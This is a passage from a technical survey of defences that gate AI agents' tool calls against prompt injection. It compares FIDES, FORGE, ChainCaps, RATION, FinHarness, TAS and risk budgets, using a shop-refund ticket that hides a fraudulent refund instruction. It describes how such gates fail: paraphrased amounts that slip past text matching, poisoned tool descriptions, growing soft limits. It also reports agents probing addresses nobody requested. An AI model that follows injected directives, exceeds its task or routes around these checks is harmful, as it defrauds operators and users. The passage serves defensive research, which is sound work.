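Hiding values from the planner brings another risk. If a user asks a banking agent to pay an invoice, the planner can pass on the account number without seeing it. The invoice's text then can't influence the planner's decision to pay, but whoever wrote the invoice still chooses who gets the money. The policy in the FIDES experiments would allow that payment because it ignored the labels of a transfer's arguments.

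Hiding text works best when the task does not depend on it. Kolluri and colleagues tested this on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit to post a comment or upvote a post while attackers plant instructions in the pages. Without protection, the attacks diverted the agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. When the system hid all user-written text, no attack succeeded and the agent needed no human approval. The agent also completed more tasks in seven of the eight combinations of model and site, and as many in the eighth, because the planted text no longer distracted it. But an agent can upvote a post without knowing what it says, so the result is little evidence of how well hiding would work for support tickets.

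Passing variables around takes extra steps, which cost money. Kolluri and colleagues estimate that, with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, FIDES costs 1.6 to 4.3 times as much per task as an ordinary agent behind the same gate. They also estimate that CaMeL, FIDES and similar defences reduce task completion by up to 30%.

### Judging each argument by its origin

A gate can also let the planner read the ticket and then check where each part of the proposed call came from. If the shop added an argument to `issue_refund` for the account that receives the money, it could set a separate rule for each argument.

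| Argument | Permitted origin |
|---|---|
| Order number | The staff request, or the ticket if the order belongs to the ticket's author |
| Amount | The shop's order records |
| Destination account | The shop's payment records |

Under these rules, the customer in ticket 5513 gets a refund to the account that paid for the machine, and nobody can redirect the money by writing a different account number in a ticket. But the fraudulent refund in ticket 5512 also passes. Its order number is genuine and the money goes back to the account that paid, so every argument has a permitted origin. The problem is the reason for the refund, which came from the customer and doesn't appear in any argument.

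Palumbo and colleagues address this with an additional rule in FORGE, their gate. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result in a graph, with links from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Before a call runs, FORGE evaluates a set of rules against the graph. The rules are in Datalog, a language that programmers first developed for querying databases. For AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues wrote rules that amount to the following:

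- If the context is tainted, every destination of an outgoing call must appear in the user's request or in records that the operator maintains.
- The user must have asked for that kind of effect, such as a deletion or a cancellation. Only the original request counts as asking.
- With a few exceptions, the specific target must also come from the request or the operator's records, or be the item that the user's own criterion picks out.

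The last rule covers requests such as "delete the largest file", where the user doesn't name the file. FORGE finds the largest file in the listing and compares it with the one the agent chose. An agent could get around a simple version of this check by deleting the largest file and listing the files again, so that the next largest would pass. A search that returned only the attacker's chosen file would also let that file pass. FORGE therefore refuses the call if any listing in the context has a different largest file.

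These rules would stop both the fraud in ticket 5512 and the honest refund in ticket 5513, because the staff member told the agent to "deal with" each ticket without asking for a refund. Even if the staff member wrote "refund the broken machine in ticket 5513", the tested rules would refuse an order number that appeared only in the ticket. FORGE allows a refund when the staff member has already decided on it and typed the order number, even if the agent read an unrelated ticket earlier in the day. It does not allow the agent to decide on a refund based on what a customer wrote.

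On AgentDojo, this was still enough to recover more than half of the lost tasks. The figures below are averages over five rounds with GPT-4o, each with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks. In every configuration, the agent also received the user's request again after each batch of tool results, which helps it keep to its task.

| Defence | Benign utility | User's task completed under attack | Attack success rate |
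|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES policies, whole context | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| FORGE, each argument | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

When calculating the attack success rate, Palumbo and colleagues left out attacks in which the gate had blocked every call the attacker wanted. Of 4,745 attacks, 10 still succeeded against FORGE. All 10 made the agent recommend a particular hotel in its answer, which involves no tool call.

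Checking each argument also made refusals less damaging. FORGE refused at least one call in 151 of the 485 ordinary runs, and the agent still completed the task in 36 of them. The whole-context policy refused at least one call in 287 runs, and the agent completed the task in only 10 of those. Once the context is tainted, that policy would refuse most alternative calls too, whereas under FORGE an agent that has used the wrong address can try again with the right one.

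The new risk is an attack that fits the user's request. In one AgentDojo case, the user wants the best-rated Paris hotel below a price limit for certain dates, and the attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel for the same dates. FORGE's rules did not cover price limits or hotel ratings, so they allowed the booking in three runs where the agent did not receive the request again. Rule authors have to foresee such cases for every tool. Palumbo and colleagues wrote their rules for a public benchmark and tested one type of attack, so an operator with other tools should expect more gaps than the 0.2% suggests.

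Rules can also be too strict. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate an airline's written policy into Datalog five times. Two of the translations matched the hand-written version on a small test. Across all five, the agent failed 8 of 75 runs, 7 of them on legitimate cancellations of one booking. The translated rules required a recognised reason or a fresh confirmation for every cancellation, but the airline's policy did not.

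One alternative to a check in code is to show the model where each text came from and let it weigh the sources. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) uses 450 controlled tasks to test how far models do this. Like FORGE, the study treats authority as specific to each part of a call. For example, an old address in the agent's memory has no bearing on whether to send an email, but it competes with the correct recipient. When the researchers changed only the source marking on a competing piece of evidence, from trusted to untrusted, the model's action changed in 5.4% of cases, so models respond to these markings to some extent. But in 2.4% of comparisons, the model chose wrongly when the researchers removed one piece of valid evidence, and correctly when they also removed the unauthorised alternatives. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so these rates do not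 predict how often deployed agents fail, but they support putting the check in code.

### Why matching text loses track of an argument

Code that judges arguments by origin has to trace each value to its source, but a model writes every argument as new text, and its output doesn't record which source it used. The obvious method is to search the rest of the context for the same text, but this fails when the model rewords what it has read.

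Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) state this limit in *The Claws in Plain Sight* for a monitor they built to keep private data out of tool calls. They had found that instructing the model to protect the data was not enough. In their test, an agent had access to an invented customer's age, gender, income and occupation, and a planted memo claimed that an outgoing form required these details. The agent copied at least one of them into the tool call in 40 of the 90 sessions in which its instructions restricted their use.

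Before the call runs, the monitor checks the arguments for exact copies of the protected values, for marker strings planted in the data, and for the outputs of conversions that the developer has registered. If the developer has registered that an income of $175,000 maps to the "premium" tier, the monitor can block "premium" in a marketing call even though the income does not appear. It cannot detect arbitrary paraphrases or unregistered conversions, so if the model writes "earns well above the average", the call goes out. In a check on replayed calls, it blocked all 21 prohibited calls and let through all 3 permitted ones, but Dong and colleagues had built those calls around exact values, which the monitor is designed to recognise.

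A gate that traced untrusted text this way would have the same problem. Suppose a customer's ticket contains an instruction to promise €5,000 in compensation, and the agent writes "five thousand euros" in its reply. A gate that compared the reply with the ticket would find no matching figure and could treat the amount as coming from somewhere else. An attacker who knew about the comparison could ask the agent to write the amount in words.

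The harm from a missed match depends on whether the gate uses matches to block calls or to permit them. Dong and colleagues' monitor blocks a call when it finds a match, so a paraphrase gets through. FORGE permits destinations that match the user's request, so a paraphrase leads to a refusal. For example, if the user writes "my landlord" and the agent fills in an account number, FORGE will refuse the payment unless the operator's records contain that number. This inconveniences the user but doesn't help the attacker. A gate that labels the whole context doesn't need matching, but it refuses far more calls.

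### Permissions that shrink as data moves

A trust label ranks texts on a single scale, but two equally trusted texts may need different limits on where they can go. In ChainCaps, each value carries a set of permissions listing where it may still go. Jiang and colleagues call this set a budget, but the agent doesn't spend it, and it is unrelated to the risk budget in the gate's budget test.

When a tool combines several values, the result keeps only the permissions that all of them share and that the tool itself passes on:

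```
permissions(result) = passes_on(tool) ∩ permissions(x1) ∩ ... ∩ permissions(xn)

allow a call only if every value that contributed to it
has the permission that the call needs
```

In Jiang and colleagues' example, an agent summarises a salary spreadsheet together with public news. The agent may show the salaries only to the user, but it may send the news anywhere. The summary gets the intersection of these permissions, so it can appear on the user's screen but not in an outgoing message. Because an intersection never adds a permission, no chain of tools can give data a permission that its sources lacked. Sets also make policies compact. A set covers ten possible destinations with ten yes-or-no entries, while a system that used a single label per value would need 1,024 labels to cover every combination.

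Permission sets do not solve the shop's problem. If the shop allows ticket text in replies but not in refunds, the refund for ticket 5513 stays blocked, as it was under the trust rule. If the shop also allows ticket text in refunds, that refund goes through, but so does the fraud in ticket 5512.

ChainCaps also has to handle values that the model writes from memory of its context, so it keeps one permission set for the whole context, narrows it whenever new text arrives, and applies it to everything the model writes afterwards. This is a more detailed form of taint, and it causes many of the wrongly blocked calls that the reset at task boundaries reduces. When Jiang and colleagues removed this context tracking, the share of recorded attacks that ChainCaps blocked fell by 7 percentage points, so an operator who switches it off to regain usefulness lets those attacks through.

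In live tests with five models, ChainCaps reduced attack success from between 25% and 68% to at most 4.8%, and the agents completed at least 96% of harmless tasks. However, there were only 26 harmless tasks, and the results depended heavily on the files in which developers describe what each tool may do. In a separate test with expert descriptions, ChainCaps blocked every attack and the agents completed every harmless task, but with naive descriptions it blocked 27.3% of attacks and they completed only half of the harmless tasks. Jiang and colleagues report that ChainCaps blocked more recorded attacks than FIDES, but they tested a simplified stand-in for FIDES that had one label per value. The real FIDES records who may read each piece of data, so the comparison does not show which system is better.

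### Planning so that fewer calls need approval

When refused calls go to a person, the cost of the trust rule is the number of interruptions, and an agent can reduce it by choosing its steps with the policy in mind. Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of this, which they call autonomy metrics:

```
v(run)         = number of calls in the run that do not comply with the policy
approval load  = sum of v(run) over all successfully completed tasks
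TCR@k          = share of all tasks completed with v(run) ≤ k
```

TCR stands for task completion rate. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, completes three of them with 0, 1 and 3 non-compliant calls, and fails the fourth. Its approval load is 4. Its TCR@0, the share of tasks it completes with no approvals, is 25%. Its TCR@1, the share it completes with at most one approval per task, is 50%. With unlimited approvals, the rate is 75%.

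Kolluri and colleagues built the agent PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES to improve these numbers. Each tool's description includes the policy that applies to it, and the agent can see the label of its own context. Before it opens a variable that holds untrusted text, it has to explain why it needs the text and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. If none of those calls is high impact, it can read the text and accept the taint. Otherwise it can ask the user to endorse the text, which changes the label to trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse it once instead of giving ten separate approvals.

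The table shows AgentDojo results for the oldest and newest of the four models. "Approve everything" is an agent without labels that asks for approval before each high-impact call.

| Agent | GPT-4o: approval load | GPT-4o: TCR@0 | GPT-4o: unlimited approvals | GPT-5: approval load | GPT-5: TCR@0 | GPT-5: unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 59.4 | 28.0% | 72.2% | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
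| Ordinary agent with labels | 39.4 | 38.4% | 72.2% | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 7.8 | 50.3% | 56.3% | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| PRUDENTIA | 23.8 | 42.5% | 61.4% | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA needed less than a fifth as many approvals as FIDES and completed far more tasks without help. With GPT-4o, however, it needed three times as many approvals as FIDES and completed fewer tasks without help, so planning around a policy evidently takes a capable model. The approval load can also make a weak agent look better than it is, because it leaves out failed tasks. FIDES had an approval load of only 7.8 with GPT-4o partly because it completed 56.3% of the tasks, compared with 72.2% for the ordinary agent.

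Endorsing a text is riskier than approving a single call because the endorsement covers everything the text leads to. A staff member who had asked about descaling would probably be puzzled by a request to approve a €180 refund on order 7731. If they were instead asked to endorse ticket 5512, they would see an ordinary question about a coffee machine with a directive further down, and if they missed the directive, the refund would run without another check. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that a person would catch malicious calls, so their results do not measure this risk. People also pay less attention as requests pile up, which is a reason to ask rarely.

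### Whether the guarantee is worth the lost tasks

Kolluri and colleagues, who support strict gates, dispute the usual way of measuring the loss. They point out that earlier studies compared a gated agent that gets no human help with an ungated agent that may do anything, as if a person had approved every call in advance. Real products often don't give agents that freedom. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, can read files on its own but asks the user before other tool calls. Compared with an agent restricted in this way, one with labels completes as many tasks and, with GPT-4o, needs about a third fewer approvals, since the gate interrupts only when a call breaks the policy. They also argue that a defence that only makes attacks less likely is unacceptable for security-critical work.

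The case against strict gates rests on tasks in which the agent cannot know its next step until it has read something, such as working through a list in an email or finding out why a program crashes and then fixing it. CaMeL excludes such tasks by design, and Kolluri and colleagues accept that no agent can solve them just by passing hidden text from tool to tool. The user then has to endorse the text or approve the calls, even though they delegated the open-ended work to avoid supervising it. Someone who wants an agent for such work may prefer the tool filter that Palumbo and colleagues compared with FORGE. The filter completed 73.4% of ordinary tasks and let through 3.1% of attacks, while FORGE completed 62.5% and let through 0.2%.

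Those three percentage points are about 140 more successful attacks in 4,745 attempts, and an attacker can try as often as they like. That trade-off is poor for an agent that moves money, but may be reasonable for one that arranges meetings. Strict blocking also seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. On GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA's completion rate was 19 percentage points lower without any approvals than with unlimited approvals. On GPT-5, it was 7 points lower.

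A better planner will not unblock the refund for ticket 5513, because the only evidence that the machine was broken is the customer's word. The shop can have a person approve such refunds, or get the evidence from a source that customers cannot write to. If warehouse staff record each returned machine and its condition, an agent can issue refunds based on those records without reading the customer's ticket.

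## How does a remaining risk budget decide whether a call may run?

An agent can do serious harm through many calls that a gate would allow one at a time. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction hidden in a log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission to restart the service, and a single restart does little damage, but constant restarts keep it offline. A risk budget can stop this because it keeps a running total of risk across calls.

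The idea comes from access control for people. In 2004 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed that access decisions should explicitly include how much risk is acceptable. In 2007 Pau-Chen Cheng and colleagues published an experiment on quantified risk-adaptive access control. According to Du and colleagues, later work mostly concerned estimating the risk of a single access, and few organisations put the idea into practice. They suggest that ordinary permissions worked well enough for human users because most people act in good faith, fear the consequences of misconduct and work at a limited speed. An agent makes calls at machine speed, and consequences do not deter it.

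### Price, compare, subtract

The following version of the gate's budget test charges double for a high-impact call once the context is tainted.

```
price = base_price(call)
if high_impact(call) and tainted(context):
    price = 2 * price

if price > remaining:
    refuse
else:
    remaining = remaining - price
    run the call
```

Suppose the coffee-machine shop still gives each ticket a budget of 250 points and deducts 1 point per euro refunded. It also deducts 1 point for a search and 20 for a reply. The agent has read ticket 5512 and follows the injected instruction.

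| Proposed call | Base price | Price charged | Points before | Result | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_docs` | 1 | 1 | 250 | Runs | 249 |
| `issue_refund`, €180 | 180 | 360 | 249 | Refused | 249 |
| `issue_refund`, €100 | 100 | 200 | 249 | Runs | 49 |
| `reply_to_customer` | 20 | 40 | 49 | Runs | 9 |
| `reply_to_customer` | 20 | 40 | 9 | Refused | 9 |

The €180 refund would have run without the higher risk weight. The customer can still get up to €124, because a refused call uses none of the budget and the agent can try again with a smaller amount. The trust rule would have refused both refunds. Weighting the risk instead allows small refunds, whether honest or fraudulent, so the shop accepts a limited loss in return for fewer interruptions.

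Every refund here begins with a ticket, which is untrusted text, so doubling a refund's deduction from the risk budget has the same effect as halving the refund limit for everybody. The larger deduction only treats runs differently if some of them haven't read untrusted text, for example when a staff member types an order number and an amount into a new conversation.

The budget also needs a scope. If each ticket has its own 250 points, a customer who files ten tickets gets ten budgets. A shared daily budget would cap the total, but one malicious ticket could then use it up and block legitimate refunds until the next day. A model can also propose several calls at once. If the gate checks two €100 refunds against the same 249 points before it subtracts the points for either, both will run.

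The risk of a refund is naturally measured in euros, but a reply or a deletion has no comparable unit. An operator can set risk values by hand, as Aljumaily and colleagues did with their severity scores, or ask a language model to estimate the risk of each call. The operator can instead count something measurable, such as calls or tokens, and use past runs to decide how many are normal.

### Adding the scores or taking the highest

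The risk of a call depends on the tool, the arguments and the context, so a gate that uses a single number has to combine them. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, use a weighted sum and send the call to a person if the result reaches a threshold τ:

```
R(call) = w_tool * r(tool) + w_args * r(arguments) + w_context * r(context)

require approval if R(call) ≥ τ
```

The table applies this to the shop with illustrative weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and a threshold of 0.7. The last column shows the highest of the three scores instead.

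| Call | Tool | Arguments | Context | Weighted sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of €180 after reading ticket 5512 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| Search after reading ticket 5512 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| Refund of €180 in a clean context | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.39 | 0.9 |

The fraudulent refund scores 0.69, just under the threshold, so it runs without approval. The tool is dangerous and the context is the least trusted possible, but the arguments look harmless, and their low score keeps the total below the threshold. An argument score of 0.2 would have raised the total to 0.72 and stopped the call. The weighted sum therefore gives a lower total to attacks that argument checks already miss.

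Using the maximum score stops the refund after the ticket, but it also stops the search and the refund in a clean context. If the weights add up to 1, a weighted sum cannot exceed the highest score, so at the same threshold the maximum always interrupts at least as often as the sum. The shop would do better with the lower of the tool and context scores, which expresses the trust rule's condition as a number. That gives 0.9 for the refund after the ticket, 0.1 for the search and 0 for the refund in a clean context.

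Sigdel and Baral's gate also has budgets for calls, retries and cost. One example policy allows ten shell commands a minute, and one sample task has a budget of 40 calls. They tested five levels of strictness in 225 runs. They altered 20% of eligible calls to make them unsafe or invalid, then replayed the sequences of calls through simulated tools, without a language model. Format checks and tool allow-lists blocked none of the unsafe actions. Adding argument rules and budgets blocked 59.7%, and adding approvals and redaction raised this to 68.1%. The task success rate, already low at 35.6%, fell to 13.3% and then to 6.7%.

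The clearest evidence that the budgets had an effect is that the number of calls fell from 3.3 to 1.7 times the minimum needed. Sigdel and Baral introduced argument rules and budgets together, so their test can't be used to determine how many unsafe actions the budgets blocked. The test provides even less evidence about the risk score, because the strictest level required only 0.022 approvals per task on average.

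### A running total that only changes the judge

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FINHARNESS*, take the maximum for each call and then add up the results across calls. Their system, FinHarness, protects agents that handle loans, insurance and other financial work. Before each tool call, it computes five scores:

- The tool's permission level scores between 0.10 and 0.80.
- A match on a list of dangerous parameters scores 0.85.
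- Unusual arguments, such as a large amount, score up to 0.70.
- Warning signs in the business facts the agent has read score up to 0.70.
- A suspicious order of calls, such as a critical change without an earlier verification, scores up to 0.60.

The call's risk is the highest of these scores and the risk score of the user's conversation. Jia and colleagues set the numbers by hand to reflect an order of severity and did not fit them to data. The conversation's score is a weighted sum of weak signals, such as a large amount, unless a strong signal, such as an attempt at coercion, overrides the sum.

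FinHarness then adds the risks of the last five calls. If the total exceeds 1.0, a stronger language model judges the proposed call. Otherwise, a cheaper model judges it. The total therefore determines only which model judges the call, not whether the call is blocked. In Jia and colleagues' example, an attacker seeks approval for a suspicious invoice in five steps, each with a risk score of 0.22. The total is 0.88 after four steps and 1.10 after five, so the stronger model judges the last step, and the agent passes the case to a person.

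Because the window covers only five calls, it limits the rate of risk but not the total over a long run. Five steps that score 0.20 each add up to exactly 1.0, which does not exceed the limit, so a run of a thousand such steps would never reach the stronger judge. A single very risky call can also miss the stronger judge. If the first call of a run scores 0.85, the total is still below 1.0, so the cheaper judge decides.

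On FinVault, a benchmark with 107 attacks and 107 legitimate cases, FinHarness reduced attack success from 38.3% to 15.0%, while approval of legitimate cases fell slightly, from 41.1% to 39.3%. Using the stronger judge for every call reduced attack success further, to 8.4%, but required 4.7 times as many calls to that judge. The running total thus saves money on judging, but about seven more of the 107 attacks succeed.

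### RATION's hard and soft limits

Du and colleagues at Perplexity, Purdue University and Rutgers University built RATION, the most fully tested budget system of this kind. It checks several limits separately instead of combining risks into a single score, and it treats each limit according to its origin.

Hard limits come mainly from the user's request. Before the task starts, a language model reads the request and extracts up to three kinds of rule: permitted values for an argument, a maximum for a single call, and a maximum across the whole task. For example, it would extract one permitted recipient and a maximum of two emails from "Email the report to alice@example.org, using at most two messages". The model may record only what the user stated. A list of permitted tools, drawn from past runs of similar tasks, is also a hard limit. If a call breaks a hard limit, RATION blocks the call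 and tells the agent which limit it broke.

RATION sets soft limits only from past runs. The language model assigns the request to a category, such as "payments" or "scheduling", and RATION looks up three quantities for that category: all tool calls, calls that change data or contact outsiders, and tokens. Each soft limit is the 95th percentile of harmless past runs, so about one harmless run in twenty would exceed it. With fewer than 20 past runs, the limit is the highest value on record. When a call would exceed a soft limit, RATION holds it and prompts the agent to reread the user's request. The agent may then propose the same call again. After each hold, RATION multiplies that limit by 1.5.

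Plain code checks the limits during the run, so an injected instruction cannot override the monitor's decisions. A language model writes the rules, but it reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, which Du and colleagues assume are trustworthy. If the model fails twice to produce valid rules from the request, RATION continues without them.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on AgentDojo and three other benchmarks. DTap covers 14 domains, such as medicine, travel and software, with attacks that an automated attacker developed against a stand-in agent. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks in which the agent must adapt its plan to what it finds. Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers ten professional roles. In each pair of figures, the first is the result without RATION and the second is the result with it.

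| Benchmark | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

None of the 13 other defences had both lower attack success and higher utility under attack than RATION on any of the four benchmarks. On DTap, for example, a tool filter let through only 11.2% of attacks, but the agent completed 27.3% of the users' tasks. On DTap's telecom tasks, RATION used about a third more tokens than an unprotected agent.

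The near-zero results are less impressive than they look because Du and colleagues ran only DTap with GPT-5.4 and used the older GPT-4.1 for the other three benchmarks. They explain that attacks on GPT-5.4 without any defence succeeded 0.0% of the time on AgentDyn and 0.2% on AgentDojo, which left almost nothing for a defence to prevent. DTap is therefore the better guide to how much RATION adds to a recent model.

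Results on DTap also varied widely by domain. In customer service, attack success fell from 40.6% to 4.0%, but in medicine it fell only from 48.5% to 39.4%. In software tasks it fell from 69.7% to 35.3%, and the agent completed fewer of the users' tasks under attack, 85.4% compared with 97.5%. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a tool that accepts free-form commands gives the monitor few separate arguments to check, which may partly explain the software result.

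### How much the running totals contributed

Du and colleagues switched on the limits one after another to see which were effective. The table shows attack success on DTap's telecom tasks and on AgentDyn.

| Limits switched on | Carries a running total? | DTap, telecom | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| User's rules for single calls | No | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| + User's totals for the task | Yes | 14.7% | 9.1% |
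| + List of permitted tools | No | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| + Soft limits from past runs | Yes | 6.4% | 1.4% |

On the telecom tasks, checks on individual calls account for 33.4 of the 35.9 percentage points by which attack success fell. Running totals account for the other 2.5, all from totals that users had stated. On AgentDyn, running totals account for 17.8 of 52.3 points, or about a third. This split depends on the order in which the limits were added, because a later limit can only stop attacks that the earlier ones missed. Even so, most of RATION's protection comes from ordinary rules about who may receive an email and which tools suit the task.

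On AgentDyn, the soft limits stopped another 4.5% of attacks, but they also reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. The exact level of the limits made little difference to attack success, which was 1.1% with limits at the 80th percentile, 1.4% at the 95th, and 1.0% at the highest recorded value.

RATION would let the fraudulent refund run. The staff member asked the agent to "deal with" ticket 5512, so RATION can't extract a limit on the amount or recipient from the request. Past runs in the same category include refunds, so `issue_refund` is on the list of permitted tools. One refund and one reply are also a normal number of calls.

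Budgets are more useful when an agent goes beyond its task without an attacker's influence. Du and colleagues ran 12 web tasks in which the requested page returned a "not found" error. Without a defence, the agent did something unsafe in 83.3% of these runs, mostly by probing other addresses that the user had not asked for. In 18 tasks where the site rejected requests for arriving too quickly, the rate was 11.1%. RATION reduced both rates to zero, while the best of the other defences reduced the "not found" rate only to 25.0%. A budget helps here because each extra attempt looks reasonable on its own, and the problem shows only in the total. However, the samples are small, and a language model classified the runs as safe or unsafe.

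### Attackers who know the limits

Du and colleagues ran adaptive tests in which automated attackers had a description of RATION and up to 200 attempts at each DTap telecom task. Attack success rose from 6.4% with the benchmark's own attacks to 12.0% with one adaptive method and 15.7% with another.

Every successful attack from these two methods worked through a tool's description, which RATION treats as trusted. In one case, a user asked for the total of an internet bill. The attacker had edited the description of the tool that looks up bills, adding a false billing rule to round up to the next ten dollars. The agent looked up the right customer, received $75.89 and reported $80.00. It made one ordinary call with correct arguments, so no limit applied.

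When Du and colleagues restored the original tool descriptions before each run and let the attackers try again, both attack methods succeeded in only 1.2% of cases. That is encouraging, but the test covered only one of 14 domains, and RATION already worked well there. They did not run an adaptive test on the medical tasks, where ordinary attacks still succeeded 39.4% of the time.

RATION also depends on good records. When Du and colleagues derived the limits from invented requests instead of past ones, attack success changed by less than one percentage point on all four benchmarks, but benign utility fell from 80.0% to 48.3% on ASB and from 63.3% to 53.3% on AgentDyn. They built their records from runs without attacks, but a company's own logs may include runs that an attacker hijacked. Those runs would raise the soft limits and add the tools the attacker used to the permitted list.

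### A soft limit slows a run but doesn't bound it

Since each intervention multiplies the soft limit by 1.5, the limit grows exponentially:

```
limit after n interventions = L * 1.5^n
```

Suppose an agent may make L = 4 calls that change data. RATION holds the fifth call and raises the limit to 6, then holds the seventh and raises the limit to 9, then holds the tenth. An agent that insists every time can make 100 such calls after 8 interventions and 1,000 after 14. Interventions become rarer as the run goes on. For example, this limit does not interrupt the agent between the 69th call and the 103rd.

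The other two soft limits would add some interruptions, but they grow in the same way. Each intervention only asks the agent to think again, and an agent that believes the injected directive may conclude that the call is necessary. The soft limits therefore give a hijacked agent several chances to recover, and the AgentDyn results suggest that agents sometimes do, but in RATION only a total stated by the user caps the damage.

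An operator can make a soft limit hard by stopping the run or involving a person after a fixed number of interventions. With two interventions allowed, the agent in the example could make at most 9 such calls. Du and colleagues designed the growing limit for benchmarks where nobody is available to answer, and suggest asking the user in interactive products.

### Budgeting for the worst outcome

A gate has to price a call before it knows the result, and a usually harmless call may occasionally be disastrous. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, price a call by its worst likely outcomes rather than by its average. Their system, TAS, works as follows:

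1. The agent proposes an action, and its model generates several possible outputs for that action.
2. TAS gives each output a cost, based partly on fixed rules about tools, secrets and outside recipients, and partly on a language model's judgement.
3. It sorts the costs, keeps the most expensive ones and averages them, with more weight on the highest.
4. If this estimate is below the remaining budget, the action runs. If the two are equal, the action runs and the task then ends.
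5. If the estimate is higher, TAS rejects the action and asks for another. After a fixed number of failed retries, for example three, it ends the task with a safe standard answer.

TAS then subtracts the cost of the actual outcome, so one risky step leaves less room for the next.

Suppose a reply has 20 sampled outcomes, of which 19 score 1 risk point each and one, which reveals another customer's address, scores 16. The overall average is 1.75, but the average of the two worst outcomes is 8.5. With 6 points left in the budget, a gate that used the overall average would send the reply, but TAS would reject it because it uses the average of the worst outcomes.

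In tests on ASB with four models, TAS reduced the average success rate of indirect prompt injection from 48.6% to 29.7%, while benign utility rose slightly, from 61.8% to 63.6%. When Pan and colleagues replaced the tail estimate with an ordinary average, attack success rose to 46.8%, almost the level without any defence. When they removed the budget, it rose to 55.0%, higher than with no defence, so the other parts of the system did not help on their own. On AgentDojo, TAS reduced attack success from 47.5% to 3.9% with GPT-4o. With GPT-5.2, attack success fell from 6.8% to 1.4% and utility stayed about the same.

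Sampling can miss rare outcomes. With 20 samples, an outcome that occurs 1% of the time appears in only about 18% of checks, and when it doesn't appear, it adds nothing to the call's estimated risk. An attacker can also try to make a dangerous call look low-risk, because the language model that judges the risk receives the current context, which may contain the injected directive. The simple gate avoids this second problem because it uses fixed risk values.

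### When the overall budget hides the harm

A budget can also be an error rate that an operator will tolerate, rather than an amount that a run uses up. Conformal risk control is a statistical method that uses labelled examples to set how suspicious an item may be before the system rejects it, so that the expected error rate on similar future items stays within the budget. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) examined this method for tool calls in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* and found that an operator can meet an overall budget while the most dangerous arguments go unprotected.

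They sort arguments by role. A target, such as an email recipient or a payment account, determines where an action goes, while content, such as the body of an email, may often reflect untrusted text without harm. An error means that untrusted text changed an argument against the user's intent and the gate allowed it. If p(r) is the share of arguments with role r and V(r) is the error rate for that role, then:

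```
overall error rate = sum of p(r) * V(r) over all roles

if overall error rate ≤ α, then V(r) ≤ α / p(r)
```

An overall budget protects rarer roles less. Targets made up about 12% of arguments in Rahman and colleagues' data, so a 1% overall budget permits an error rate of about 8% for targets. On InjecAgent, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, a gate with a 10% overall budget had an error rate of only 2.9% but still allowed every target argument that attackers had changed. A gate would have the same error rate if attackers redirected 29 recipients among 1,000 arguments and it missed all 29 but made no other errors.

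Rahman and colleagues therefore give each role its own threshold and budget. In a test with a 1% budget for targets, the error rate for targets was 0.0% to 0.3% across six models. However, utility was only 9.4% to 14.9%, and they computed the score with access to the attacker's text, which a real gate would not have.

A separate budget for each role also requires enough examples of that role. With n examples, the smallest budget the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% budget requires at least 99. Each calibration set contained at most 22 examples of credentials, too few for a guarantee below about 4%. Rahman and colleagues pool such rare roles, which brings back some of the averaging they wanted to avoid. The guarantee also assumes that future arguments resemble the examples. If an attacker changes methods, the guarantee fails until the operator collects new examples and resets the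 thresholds.

The same dilution can occur in a risk budget that a run uses up. If the shop counts refunds, replies and deletions against one budget, an attacker can use all of it on the most harmful calls. With separate limits for money, messages and deletions, low use of one doesn't allow more of another.

### Which harms a budget can bound

A budget limits harm only as far as its prices reflect harm:

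```
if harm(call) ≤ price(call) for every call, then
total harm ≤ total price ≤ starting budget
```

This condition is easy to meet for some harms. A refund of €100 costs the shop €100, and sending 500 unwanted emails takes 500 calls. For other harms, someone has to judge in advance how much a call counts against the budget.

| Harm | What the budget counts | Effect of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| An agent restarts a service 200 times | Restarts | Stops the run at a fixed number |
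| An agent sends a message to every customer | Messages | Caps how many customers receive it |
| An agent issues refund after refund | Euros | Caps the loss |
| An agent promises a customer €5,000 in one reply | One reply, 40 points in a tainted context | None |
| An agent emails a password to an outsider | One short message | None |
| An agent deletes the order database | One call that changes data | None, unless the price exceeds the remaining budget |

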